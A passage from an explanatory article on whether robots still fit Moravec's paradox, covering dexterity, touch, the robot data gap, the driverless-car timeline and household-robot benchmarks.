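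Tiangong Ultra's lead over humans was larger at longer distances. It ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds, about 31 per cent below the human record, compared with 10 per cent below over 100 metres. Motors don't tire as muscles do, so these records partly measure power and endurance. Cars have been faster than people for more than a century, and nobody treats that as evidence of sensorimotor skill. It is more relevant to the paradox that a two-legged machine can now stay upright at that speed.

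Robots could also do backflips before they could reliably pick up a glass. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports an explanation from Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI. Pathak showed a video of a robot skipping along a pavement and pointed out that it interacted only with the ground. He contrasted this with a person picking up a bottle, who uses vision to correct the movement continuously.

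Robots learn acrobatics in simulators. The simulated body moves much like the real one because the designers know the weight of every limb and the strength of every motor, and because nothing touches the robot between takeoff and landing. Engineers can also vary the limb weights and the floor's grip at random during training, so that the network learns movements that still work when the simulator is slightly wrong.

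A glass of water is harder to simulate. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons, and two fingertips hold it up by friction. Each finger must press with at least the weight divided by twice the friction coefficient, which measures how well two surfaces grip. That is 3 newtons if the coefficient is 0.5, and 7.5 if condensation lowers it to 0.2. A robot that learned to press with 4 newtons would carry the dry glass but drop the wet one, and if it always pressed with 10, it might crush a paper cup.

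Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, writes that a distance error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. Michael Posa, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, also considers contact the main obstacle. Posa's *Physical Learning for Robotics* proposes building the physics of contact into the network so that it needs only a fraction of today's data.

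Stairs are a less convincing example. Gordon lists them among the tasks that are still hard for many robots, but Goldberg says robot dogs walking down stairs are relatively easy to simulate. Both could be right, because four legs are steadier than two, and stairs that an engineer has measured are easier than stairs that are new to the robot.

### Brooks on touch

Three months before Physical Intelligence published its results, Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that robots would not become dexterous by learning from video of people's hands. He observed that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers found a good way to prepare the data. Speech programs received sound already split into frequency bands, image networks used a structure modelled on the visual systems of animals, and language models received text cut into tokens. Engineers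 had long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has a comparable way to store touch and play it back.

Brooks then argues that people need touch to be dexterous. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need a better sense of touch than any researchers have built, and that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

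The match experiment shows that touch makes people faster, but even with numbed fingers the woman lit the match in about 28 seconds, within the 70 that Holson's rules would have allowed. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and her arm, and she had learned to handle small objects before her fingers were numbed.

Physical Intelligence's trial is a more direct test. Brooks had cited two of Holson's tasks, hanging up a dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off a hand, as things humanoids would have to be able to do. Robots without any sense of touch soon managed to clean off the peanut butter. But Brooks had also written that we can learn little from videos of a robot doing one task, because the skill doesn't generalise well beyond it. A robot that needs separate training for every chore is consistent with that.

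Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. He does not dismiss machine learning, and he praises an MIT experiment that collects better data. In the experiment, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from their own. As they handle objects with the robot hand, the system records its finger movements and touch-sensor readings.

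### Goldberg on the data gap

To quantify the shortage of robot data, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, which companies had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

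The rate won't stay constant. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount collected every year after that, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, had already collected 22 years of data in four years, though only from machines that sort packages. A robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot, because it can start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures, as Physical Intelligence's robots did.

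Goldberg also considers using online video. His main objection is that programs can't yet recover finger movements precisely enough from a flat image. His estimate that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video looks low, since people add about 30,000 years annually at the upload rate YouTube reports, but a larger total would not solve this problem. He recommends combining machine learning with older engineering methods so that robots can do useful work now and collect data while they do it.

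### Replies from robot-learning researchers

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence share Goldberg's doubts about relying on simulation alone. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they argue that a single large model can still become general if it learns from enough varied data and from robots' own attempts at real tasks. Other researchers also want more data but disagree about what kind. The company Generalist, whose chief executive helped invent vision-language-action models, trains its model from scratch on data from wearable devices. It thinks that what a model has already learned from text and pictures can get in the way.

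The most relevant evidence against the complaint that robots learn one chore at a time is π0.7, a model that Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. The Rundown Robotics reports that it operated an air fryer despite having almost no training data about the appliance. It also carried out the steps of cooking a sweet potato with spoken coaching, and matched or beat models trained specifically for coffee and laundry. The company calls the result early-stage. If other laboratories can repeat it, Holson's estimate of ten times more data for each step may be too pessimistic.

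### From the first drive to a taxi service

Driving avoids the problem of contact with varied objects, since a car normally touches only the road, but driverless cars still took a long time to go from successful tests to a service people could use. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. Google's project, which became Waymo, was driving on public roads in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, but Holson told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The wait from 2009 was therefore between eleven and fifteen years, depending on the city.

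Much of that time went into dealing with rare events. In the United States about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so a million miles without a death is almost no evidence that a company's cars are as safe as human drivers. Goldberg adds that Waymo's cars still get guidance from remote human operators in unfamiliar situations, and that the company combines learning with conventional engineering.

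A household robot could be useful while still making mistakes, because a dropped plate is far less serious than a car crash. But a robot that puts away 40 dishes a day and drops one in a hundred would drop about twelve a month, and few families would keep it. Homes also differ more from one another than roads do, and a company can't map each one as carefully as Waymo maps a city.

If household robots took as long as Waymo did, counting from Physical Intelligence's trial, people could buy a useful one between 2036 and 2040. Holson is more optimistic. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Scientific American reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that a solution was a few years away. Nvidia sells the processors that robot makers use for training.

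### Robots in places they have not seen before

Robots already do useful physical work where the surroundings vary little. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages, but a few times an hour they drop one and a person helps. Companies have also changed the objects to suit the robots. Brooks says packaging and suction grippers developed together, so many online orders now arrive in soft packages that a suction cup can lift easily. He also says nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

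Independent evidence of how robots perform in unfamiliar homes is still scarce, because most demonstrations come from robot companies. Stanford researchers run a test called BEHAVIOR, which defines 1,000 household activities in simulated homes. Stanford's *Announcing the 1st BEHAVIOR Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025* says that even the best robot-learning systems struggle with how long and complex these activities are. The winning entry scored about 26 per cent on 50 of the tasks, with credit for partial completion. These results are from 2025, and a simulator can make handling objects look easier or harder than it is.

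The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing tested real robots on some workplace tasks. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* describes a contest in which robots had 30 minutes to plug in and unplug the charging cables of three electric cars. That is ten minutes per car for a task that takes a driver well under one. In another event, many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper without an operator. The organisers set up these tasks, so the results don't show how the robots would perform in an ordinary office.

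People who build or study robots remain cautious about household robots. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) quotes Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, who is not sure his company believes in household humanoids in the foreseeable future. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks there is a very long way to go, although the huge investment may speed progress. A convincing trial would test robots on the same ten chores in perhaps twenty homes their makers had never seen, and report every attempt.

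### The physical skills that still fit the paradox

Handling varied objects in an unfamiliar place still fits Moravec's paradox well. Holson thinks robots now have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", whereas Posa says they can't match even a toddler. They may be thinking of different abilities. After hundreds of demonstrations, a robot can turn a sock inside out at a familiar table, which many toddlers can't do. But a toddler can find and pick up a spoon in an unfamiliar kitchen without anyone first recording demonstrations there.

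Skills that depend on touch also still fit the paradox. Finding a key in a pocket is the clearest example, because people do it while thinking about something else and a camera can't see inside the pocket. Buttoning a shirt needs small, strong fingers as well as fine control. Cameras have replaced touch better than Holson or Brooks expected, so some delicate tasks may not belong in this group.

Walking fits the paradox less well than it did, at least where the robot has open space. A full-size two-legged robot can now outrun any person on an empty track. But few parents would let one walk down a narrow hallway with a small child, because it keeps its balance by moving its legs very quickly and forcefully when it starts to fall, and it collapses if it loses power. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from these robots when they are walking.
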